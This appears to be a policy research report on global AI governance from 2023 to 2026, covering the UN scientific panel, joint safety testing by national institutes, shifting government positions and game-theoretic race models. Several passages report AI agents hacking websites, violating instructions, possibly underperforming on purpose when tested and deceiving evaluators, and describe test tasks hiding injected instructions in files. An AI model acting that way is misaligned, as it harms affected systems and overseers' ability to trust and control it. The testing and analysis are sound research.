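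The General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's Scientific Panel over American objections. The members come from 37 countries, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

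The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and write the report themselves. They set out the evidence and the disagreements among scientists, but do not recommend policies. Mila (2026) says this is meant to keep the panel's work from becoming politicised. The published text represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best models' scores on one test of scientific reasoning rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Once models score nearly full marks, a test can no longer show which is more capable. Models may also have memorised the answers during training, and a model that recognises that it is being tested may deliberately do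 badly. Government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

The panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. Evidence is accumulating that some agents already do.

Much of the preliminary report is about who builds AI and who depends on it. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The panel argues that a country with access to foreign AI can still have little control over its safeguards or how well it suits local needs.

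The panel acknowledges substantial uncertainties. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has seen a relative fall of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel thinks the contrast suggests that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. Most studies of AI's impact come from rich, English-speaking places, so their findings may not apply elsewhere. Mila adds that the panel found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint and its effects on whole economies too uneven for firm conclusions, and that the panel did not cover military AI.

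### Where the two reports differ

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | A writing team led by Bengio | 40 appointed experts |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment on a draft | Approved the members but not the text |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and wider effects of civilian AI |
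| Latest edition | February 2026, with evidence published before December 2025 | July 2026, with some data from spring 2026 |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas | No reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems; some agents already violate instructions |

The two entries on loss of control differ less than they seem to. An agent that breaks an instruction but is easy to switch off would support the UN panel's warning without meeting the definition that Bengio and colleagues used in February. The panel also had several more months of evidence. The larger difference is in subject. The International AI Safety Report has a lot about what a frontier model might do but rather little about why developing countries keep asking for computing power and training.

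The reports agree on the main technical points, including the evidence dilemma and the weakness of current tests. This agreement is weaker evidence than if two separate groups had reached it, because Bengio and at least three others worked on both reports. Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran advised on the International AI Safety Report and sit on the UN panel.

### The network of testing institutes

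An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Several governments set up such institutes after the Bletchley summit and linked them in a network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

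Several AI safety bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain the coordinator. CADE reports that the new name reflects a longer-term emphasis on comparable, scientifically grounded testing. The new name probably also made it easier for the United States to stay.

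China has never been a member of the network. Chinese research institutions formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The network has tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute taking part.

The members' resources differ widely. Britain started the taskforce that became its institute with £100 million in 2023, while Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. An institute also needs access to models and staff who can run them, and members differ in these too.

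### The joint testing exercises

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count three published joint exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a small pilot in November 2024 on one of Meta's Llama models. Nine members of the institutes' network then tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The same nine tested AI agents, and the network published those results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The United States was the only member absent from the two larger exercises.

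*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the agent exercise. The institutes were more interested in learning how to test agents than in ranking them, so they labelled the models A to F instead of naming them. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led those on hacking.

#### Fraud and leaked information

The institutes tested two models as agents. Model A was the larger and had private weights, while Model B had open weights. Each agent had simulated tools, such as one for reading files, and received the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

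Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap. A file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or one of the tweets the user wanted to post might include a password.

Most tasks came from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. The institutes translated the tasks and tools, and Singapore ran the main tests. Staff at each institute then read the agents' steps in one to three languages and marked each attempt pass or fail. Two other models, C and D, marked the same attempts, and the organisers kept the models' verdicts separate to avoid influencing the human markers. France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

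On average, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B passed 23%. In the earlier multilingual exercise, where models only answered questions, pass rates reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, but warn that the two exercises used different models and topics.

An agent could fail these tests without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Model B's pass rate of 23% therefore doesn't mean that it did something harmful in the other 77% of cases.

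The human and AI markers often disagreed. Model C's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and Model D's in 23% to 41%. The AI markers were usually more lenient. In one task the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both AI markers classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on AI markers to save time would get its least reliable results in some of the languages that already get too little testing elsewhere.

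Human markers also disagreed with one another, for example on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Translation caused errors too, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the tool. The samples were small, so a gap of two percentage points between languages amounted to about three tasks.

#### Hacking

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on two public sets of cybersecurity puzzles. All three began with the same settings and allowed ten attempts at each puzzle. Each then changed different settings to see which ones affected the results. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis.

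Most of the changes made little difference. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Making the models' output more random lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The choice of puzzles mattered most, since both models did far worse on the harder set. A country that wanted its own developer's model to look harmless, or a rival's to look dangerous, could do much to produce that result through its choice of test.

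Results also varied from one attempt to the next. On the easier set, Model F solved 57% of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and Model E did so with 49%. Results became steadier over the first five attempts, with little improvement after that. In the fraud and leakage tests, the main results came from only one run for each model and language, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

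The exercise provides less evidence on whether different institutes would get the same answer, because Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leakage for everyone, and the three institutes in the hacking tests mostly varied different things. To check each other's findings on a frontier model, two governments would need to run the same test separately and compare the results.

#### Who gets to run the tests

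Adan and colleagues examined the documented role of every member in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from marking answers to designing tasks, but no document shows it running a model. Kenya may have been able to repeat the tests itself, but in practice it relied on results that others produced.

A government that cannot test AI models has to trust one that can, and would still have to under a future agreement. The institutes that can run these tests are mostly in rich countries allied with the United States. Many of the countries that ask for capacity-building at the UN may see little reason to accept limits based on those institutes' tests.

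The institutes have shown that technical staff from nine members can agree on tasks, share the work and publish their mistakes. But they tested anonymous models for fairly ordinary risks, and avoided biological weapons and other subjects on which a government might want to keep its findings secret. No Chinese or American institute took part, although the hacking tests used software that the American institute had written. As of November 2026, the network had apparently published no joint exercise for 16 months.

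### Has shared evidence raised support for rules?

No national government appears to have cited either report as its reason for adopting a binding rule on frontier AI. If shared evidence persuaded governments to accept such rules, one would expect some of them to have cited it.

California offers the closest example of the International AI Safety Report influencing a law. In the findings of SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, the legislature referred to the work of a state expert group, which had cited the report. The link is indirect, and California is not a national government.

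The US government made clearer use of a test in its rivalry with China. In autumn 2025 the American institute tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found that they trailed American ones in performance and security. The US Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Evidence about risk can be as useful for competing as for negotiating, particularly when only one side produces it.

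At the launch of the UN panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). At the Geneva Dialogue a few days later, he named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities (IISD, 2026). The governments' own speeches changed less, and the two that Tanner and colleagues describe could have been much the same before the panel reported. An EU official stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, while an American official stressed adoption and economic growth.

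The United States fits least well with the idea that better evidence wins government support. The evidence for several risks grew between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, but over the same period the United States went from backing the report to declining to back it. In most other countries, support came before the evidence, because governments that already worried about AI commissioned the research.

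Reports may still help without being cited. Officials from two countries can negotiate more easily if they already agree on what "incident" and "loss of control" mean, and ministers can use a report's definition without naming the source. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

### The objection that reports come too late

AI can advance considerably in the time it takes to reach consensus. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the half-hour figure would grow to roughly one and a half to four hours by the next annual edition.

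Reports can also go out of date. The attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, more than seven months after the February edition's cut-off for evidence, so a government relying on that edition would not have read about it. The attack does not disprove the judgement that current systems cannot permanently escape human control.

Bengio and colleagues have responded by publishing shorter updates between editions. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025 and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. A second update (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appeared in November and covered safeguards and risk management. The UN panel plans similar thematic briefs. Its first full annual report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific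 Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Such updates shorten the delay but do not remove it. They are most useful on a narrow question where something has clearly changed, such as a jump in what agents can do. They work less well when scientists disagree about what a result means, because settling the disagreement takes the long review that a short update is meant to avoid.

Writing the report faster would solve only part of the problem, because outside scientists can't summarise company tests they haven't seen. They would still depend on what companies chose to disclose, unless governments required companies to share their results earlier.

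## Why governments changed position between 2023 and 2026

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Canada all signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement that the other four accepted. By late 2026, France and Canada were asking for more on safety than they had in Paris, and the United States was opposing new international bodies while setting up an incident channel with China. Better evidence about AI's dangers doesn't seem to have caused these changes, since the United States withdrew its backing from the main scientific report as the evidence grew.

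| Country | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed; had just ordered developers to report safety tests | Refused to sign | Opposes new AI bodies; agreed on a dialogue and incident channel with China |
| China | Signed; wanted UN-centred rules and an equal right to develop AI | Signed | Still wants UN-centred rules; agreed on the channel; objects to curbs on catching up |
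| United Kingdom | Hosted; set up a testing institute | Refused to sign | Signed the Paris and San Francisco declarations; still without the AI law it promised |
| France | Signed; resisted strict EU rules for large models | Hosted; stressed investment and access | Convened the Paris Declaration on misuse and loss of control |
| India | Signed | Co-chaired and signed | Signed the San Francisco Declaration; backed the Russian draft at the UN |
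| Canada | Signed; had an AI bill before parliament | Signed; the bill had lapsed | Asked UN members to explore a body that could enable verification; signed the Paris Declaration |

### What changed in each capital

Days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit against paralysing AI with regulation, as Stan recalled in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026).

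Britain moved almost as far between the first two dates. The Conservative government that hosted Bletchley did not want to rush into legislation. Labour, which replaced it in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It has instead concentrated on American investment and on a business environment closer to that of the United States, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). At a G20 meeting in September 2026, Britain's innovation minister, Chris McDonald, said governments had to pursue growth while protecting public trust (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*). Two months later Britain signed the Paris Declaration.

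France moved in the opposite direction. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, France and Germany were lobbying to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for large models because they feared for their companies' competitiveness. Chatham House judges that they succeeded. In February 2025 President Macron used the Paris summit partly to announce large investments in French data centres. By November 2026 he was hosting a meeting on loss of control over AI.

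Canada changed course twice. Its AI bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Trudeau suspended parliament. That June the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would emphasize warnings and regulation less. In September 2026 Canada joined the call at the UN to explore a verification institution. Stan reports that it had also signalled it would argue at the G20 for public trust and safety.

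India's position hardly changed. It has signed most of what other governments have proposed, and Prime Minister Modi has asked throughout for wider access to AI. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, a commentary on the coming G20 summit, predicts that India will go along with the United States on growth and technology while speaking up for developing countries. India's actions in November 2026 fit that description well.

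### Changes of government

A new president is the obvious explanation for the change in American policy, which came within a day of his taking office. No AI incident or scientific finding that month could account for it. The change was smaller than the speeches suggest, though. Chatham House describes Biden's order as mainly encouraging innovation and investment, with few binding limits on developers, so Trump loosened a policy that was already permissive.

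This explanation fits the other countries much less well. In Britain, Labour came into office promising more regulation than its predecessor, but within eight months it refused to sign a summit statement that mentioned safety. Macron was president of France on all three dates. Under Mark Carney, the Canadian government became less interested in regulation and then more interested again. Even in the United States, the administration that refused to sign in Paris in 2025 signed a declaration in New Delhi a year later.

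An election can therefore change a country's position very quickly, but positions can also change without one. The winners' promises are a poor guide to which way the position will go.

### Incidents and jumps in capability

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government portal for the Medicare health scheme and several American government websites. Similar reports about other laboratories followed. Governments agreed to more on AI safety in the following five months than in the year before. The incidents may have changed their minds, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

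But two of that autumn's main initiatives began before the July attack, so it can't have prompted them. In May, US officials said they would explore a new channel for regular discussion of AI with China (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The meetings that led to the Paris Declaration started at the G7 summit in Évian in mid-June.

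A jump in AI capability is a more likely reason the US-China talks began. The American officials spoke in May, after Anthropic had announced its Mythos model and warned that it could pose a global cyber risk. That warning came before any widely known attack by runaway agents.

The incidents may still have influenced what the governments agreed. In May the Americans were considering a channel for regular talks about AI. By 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was proposing a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, The Straits Times). Between those dates, officials saw an incident of the kind that one government might need to explain to another. They may have been planning such a system all along, but the attack would at least have made it easier to justify.

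Governments don't always become more cautious when AI capabilities jump. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and at the Paris summit two weeks later several governments talked more about investment than about danger. Officials seem to have seen DeepSeek's model as evidence of a rival's progress, whereas they saw Mythos as evidence of their own vulnerability.

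Australia's record fits poorly with the idea that incidents drive support, because being attacked did not put it ahead of countries that weren't. It appears on neither published list of signatories to the Paris Declaration, which covers AI control incidents, though it did sign the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. Its absence from the Paris lists is not evidence of indifference, since the declaration is still open for signature and Australia already tests models with other countries.

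### Calls from the companies

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development for safety reasons. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI laboratories with ongoing access to the training of new models. Checkpoints would apply once a model showed specified dangerous capabilities, as The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains.

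Eleven days later Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei wanted countries to start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakens the usual claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down.

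The incident channel resembles part of what the two men asked for, but Bessent had proposed it three days before they spoke. The essay preceded his proposal and may have influenced it. The American government did not visibly respond to the requests that would have required more of it, such as verification. The morning after the Council met, Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

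Companies also give governments conflicting views, so a government can usually find a chief executive who agrees with it. Earlier that month, Altman told G20 ministers that "worry is warranted", while Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told them the greater danger was being left behind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not support the call for a slowdown either.

The companies asking for rules also have an interest in them. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few well-funded companies, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued for open models to the Council. When his staff tried to defend themselves with American closed models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open model from China. All this gives a sceptical minister a reason to discount what Amodei and Altman ask for, even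 if both are sincere.

### The United States after the summer of 2026

In the months after the incidents, the United States took some steps toward international cooperation and others away from it. If AI incidents generally made governments more willing to cooperate, the United States should have moved more consistently in that direction, because American companies built the agents involved and some of the websites the agents entered belonged to the American government.

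| Date (2026) | American words or acts |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Asks G20 members not to create institutions to govern AI |
| 20 September | Says it has proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents |
| 22 September | Trump rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI at the UN |
| Late September | Agrees to the dialogue and incident channel with China |
| 19 November | Trump opposes "globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit |
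| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" with China |

The G20 request is the most informative of the refusals because the American government had to persuade others to agree. Stan notes that US officials asked members not to set up any body that could write rules, rather than arguing for particular rules. The ministers' closing statement has six headings, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists as pro-innovation policy, opportunity and prosperity, skills, intellectual property, standards, and industrial investment. None of the headings is about safety, though work on standards could include safety testing. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system, had told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most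 immediate threat to financial stability.

The request to the G20 may have had little to do with AI. For its year as chair, the United States cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit. It has also not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to the Miami summit, as Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports. An administration that treats established institutions this way would probably oppose a new one on almost any subject, so its refusal is weak evidence that it thinks AI is safe.

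The dialogue with China fits that attitude. In a bilateral arrangement, the American government can reject any proposal and leave whenever it likes, and no international staff will write rules in its absence. A warning channel also places little burden on American companies. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Before the trip, Bessent told an audience that the two countries would keep competing in AI but needed to work together to reduce its risks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

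Trump's language changed during the autumn. In September he wanted no change to how governments treated AI. In November he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) treats the joint guardrails as a new move, and notes that Trump was under pressure from growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In that month's elections, voters in both parties had also shown that they opposed unlimited building of data centres. These pressures may have influenced him, but he did not give them as his reasons. He also gave no details of the guardrails.

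The American military did not slow down either. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, Frudd reports.

The American case is therefore evidence that incidents can help produce a bilateral agreement that is already under discussion and requires little of either government. It is also evidence that incidents on the scale of those in 2026 do not overcome an administration's objection to international institutions. A more harmful incident might, but that is untested.

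### Why China supports UN rules but not a slowdown

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the Chinese government published an initiative that called for governing AI through the UN and for every country's equal right to develop it. In September 2026 its foreign ministry was still asking for the UN to take the central role, and called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

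Chinese officials now describe the risks of AI much more specifically than they did in 2023. In the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a national cybersecurity standards committee names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee also asks developers to check safety during training, but Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the framework is only guidance.

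China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, and some security assessments must take place before launch. The rules do not put independent evaluators in laboratories during training, and they seem largely not to cover models that companies keep for their own use.

China firmly opposes slowing down. The Straits Times reports that China says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. China can support UN rules and keep both objections as long as nobody proposes rules with limits or inspectors. It would also have many friendly governments at the UN to help it shape the wording.

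A slowdown would suit China less, because it could lock in the American lead. In his essay, Amodei called for a slower pace but also warned that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing on this point. Four days before the essay appeared, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models on a large scale, which China denied.

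The incidents of 2026 are a weak test of whether danger would make China accept limits on AI. The best-known ones involved American AI agents, so Chinese officials could see them as a reason to restrain American companies rather than their own. If a Chinese model caused similar damage inside China, their response would be much more informative.

### Commercial stakes and dependence on foreign models

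Money seems to explain what governments leave out of agreements better than it explains whether they sign. Trump gave money as a reason, citing trillions of dollars. France and Germany pushed for lighter rules when they hoped to build leading AI companies of their own. But if money were the main influence, governments should have agreed to less as the commercial value of AI grew enormously between early 2025 and late 2026. They agreed to somewhat more, in forms that cost their companies little. The French AI company Mistral signed the Paris Declaration itself.

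In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic models. In response, a government whose ministries or companies rely on American AI might decide that it needs rules and tests that do not depend on American goodwill, which would make agreements among middle powers more attractive. It might instead decide to stay on good terms with Washington and avoid any initiative that Washington dislikes.

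Canada and France took up new initiatives after June, which fits the first response. But France was already worried about depending on American technology in 2023, and that worry then led it to oppose strict rules. In March 2026, before the suspension, Wilkinson and colleagues found that anxiety about access had made middle powers less interested in strict governance. Britain and Japan, which signed in both Paris and San Francisco, apparently wanted to do both.

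Many developing countries worry that safety rules will cut off their access to AI. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the Security Council against using safety as a reason to keep technology from other countries, Roytburg reports. A suspension of access gives these countries a stronger reason to cooperate on supply, but it doesn't make limits on frontier models more attractive to them.

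### Would a crisis break the deadlock?

Wilkinson and colleagues think the obstacles to cooperation are too fundamental for better summits to overcome. The United States and China want an advantage over each other, middle powers want access, and regulators have far less money and expertise than AI companies. They argue that rapid progress may come only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging, for example if AI failures froze financial markets or an autonomous weapon started a conflict.

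A crisis can change governments' positions because it concentrates harm and attention, and briefly weakens the people who would normally block a decision. Whether anything lasting follows depends on leaders presenting the event as a shared problem, someone having authority that others accept, institutions being in place to carry out decisions, and the main governments' interests being close enough for them to keep cooperating once attention fades.

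The financial crisis of 2007–08 is their most encouraging case. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood fairly well how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to intervene. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the rules.

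In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it from spreading by buying an internet domain name. Governments responded by strengthening their cyber authorities and making clearer what conduct they considered unacceptable, but they did not write a treaty.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare before a crisis. They want "off-the-shelf" treaty texts with red lines already agreed, divided into separate parts that governments could adopt quickly. Testing institutes would have a formal role in emergencies, triggered by conditions set in advance. Governments and companies would also need private diplomatic channels, better ways to share information, and tools for shutting down models.

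Events in the summer of 2026, a few months after the paper, were a small test of its argument. The harm was not very large and was unevenly shared, and no treaty text had the main governments' backing. The United States and China agreed on a channel between them, an idea that already existed. This fits the paper's claim that crises speed up existing plans but rarely create new ones. It fits nearly as well with the simpler view that the two governments would have set up the channel anyway.

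Critics can object that crises also produce secrecy and blame. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong reasons to hide weaknesses in their systems, and they warn against panic and blaming the wrong party. The reasons for secrecy get stronger after an incident, since a company may face lawsuits and a government may be accused of an attack.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only four months earlier. If officials can blame the wrong party for an incident whose origin is public, they could easily do so in the first hours of a worse one, when nobody is sure what has happened. A working incident channel and investigators whom both sides trusted might help prevent that. A prepared treaty text would not, which is a good argument for setting up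 the channel and the investigators first.

Drafting a treaty in advance can save months, but governments still have to want what it contains. The United States objects to international bodies, and China objects to inspection. A crisis would have to change those positions, and it could just as easily convince each government that it needs to get ahead of the other.

### Why six cases cannot prove a cause

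With at least six plausible causes and only six countries, several explanations fit the record equally well. The most interesting changes also happened close together. Within about six months of 2026 there was a powerful new model, a suspension of access, several incidents, appeals from company heads and three meetings between Trump and Xi. The outcome might have been the same if any one of these had not happened.

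The six governments also influence one another. Britain refused to sign in Paris alongside the United States, perhaps partly because it wanted American investment, so the two refusals aren't independent cases. All six governments had signed at Bletchley, so the sample leaves out governments that were never interested. Public statements are also a poor record of motives. Cabinet minutes would be better evidence, but historians will probably wait decades for them.

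The confidence ratings below are judgements about whether each factor changed governments' positions between 2023 and 2026.

| Factor | Direction of effect | Best case for it | Best case against it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | Towards narrow, practical agreements | The proposed US-China channel became an incident warning system after July 2026 | The dialogue and the French-led meetings began before the attack; the US still opposed new bodies | Low to medium |
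| Jumps in capability | Either way: caution if officials see a danger, competition if they see a rival's lead | US officials proposed talks with China after the Mythos announcement | DeepSeek's model came just before governments turned towards competition in Paris | Medium that it matters; low on direction |
| Changes of government | Either way | Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day | Labour promised more regulation and has not delivered it; France moved under the same president | High for the US in 2025; low elsewhere |
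| Commercial stakes | Against binding limits | France and Germany lobbied to weaken EU rules; Trump cites trillions of dollars | Governments agreed to more in 2026 although the stakes had grown | Medium to high on content; low on whether they sign |
| Dependence on foreign models | Either way: towards joint rules, or towards staying close to the supplier | Canada and France launched or joined new efforts after the June 2026 suspension | Worry about access had earlier made middle powers less keen on strict rules | Low |
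| Calls from companies | Weakly towards cooperation | Amodei and Altman asked for incident reporting, and the US and China agreed on a channel | Bessent proposed the channel before they spoke at the UN; other company heads disagreed | Low |

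## Game-theoretic models of an AI race and of agreements to stop one

No government has yet had to decide whether to accept a verified limit on frontier AI, so the record since 2023 can't show what would persuade one to. Game theory offers a way to reason about that decision. A game is a list of players, the choices each can make, and a number for how much each player values each outcome. Researchers look for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

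### Why two states may both race

Suppose two states, A and B, can each restrain their development of frontier AI or race ahead. In each cell of the table below, State A's payoff comes first and State B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain doesn't solve it, because each state would still gain 1 by breaking its promise.

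Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that only the order of the payoffs matters here, not their size. They attribute the prisoner's dilemma view to people who favour racing, and then argue against it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends that view with a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how intense the rivalry is. A state that slows down to work on safety loses security immediately, while the danger from a badly controlled system comes later. Both states therefore cut safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both states, so it largely assumes its conclusion.

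### When racing alone risks a shared disaster

Now lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, because a state that races might lose control of what it builds and suffer along with everyone else. (A disaster would lower some of the other payoffs too, but leaving them alone keeps the example simple.)

If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and 2.5 by racing. If B races, A still gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A's best choice is to do whatever B does, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both restrain and one where both race. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma. Neither state wants to race if the other restrains, but each fears being the only one to restrain.

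If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is worth more only when p is above two-thirds. If A thought B was 60% likely to restrain, A would race, even though it would rather they both restrained.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because the race would be so dangerous for everyone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues work out when a race is a trust dilemma in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses gives up speed for safety. Whether the race is a trust dilemma depends on the gap between the two states, how much the winner gains over the loser, how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad they think losing control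 would be compared with the value of a safe win.

Both sides race if they think losing control would not be very harmful, and each pauses regardless of what the other does if they think it would be terrible. For some levels of expected harm in between, they face an assurance game. In another outcome, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

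Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly open letters from experts and opinion polls. Governments may take notice of both, but the model depends on what governments believe, which the letters and polls don't measure. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

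### How inspection can make restraint pay

Inspectors can change the first game, in which a state that races alone gets 4. Suppose they detect secret racing with probability q, and a state they catch loses 2. If B restrains, A can expect 4 − 2q from racing and 3 from restraining, so restraint is better when q is more than one half. For example, cheating yields an average of 2.8 if the chance of detection is 60%, which is less than A gets from restraint, but 3.2 if the chance is 40%, which is more.

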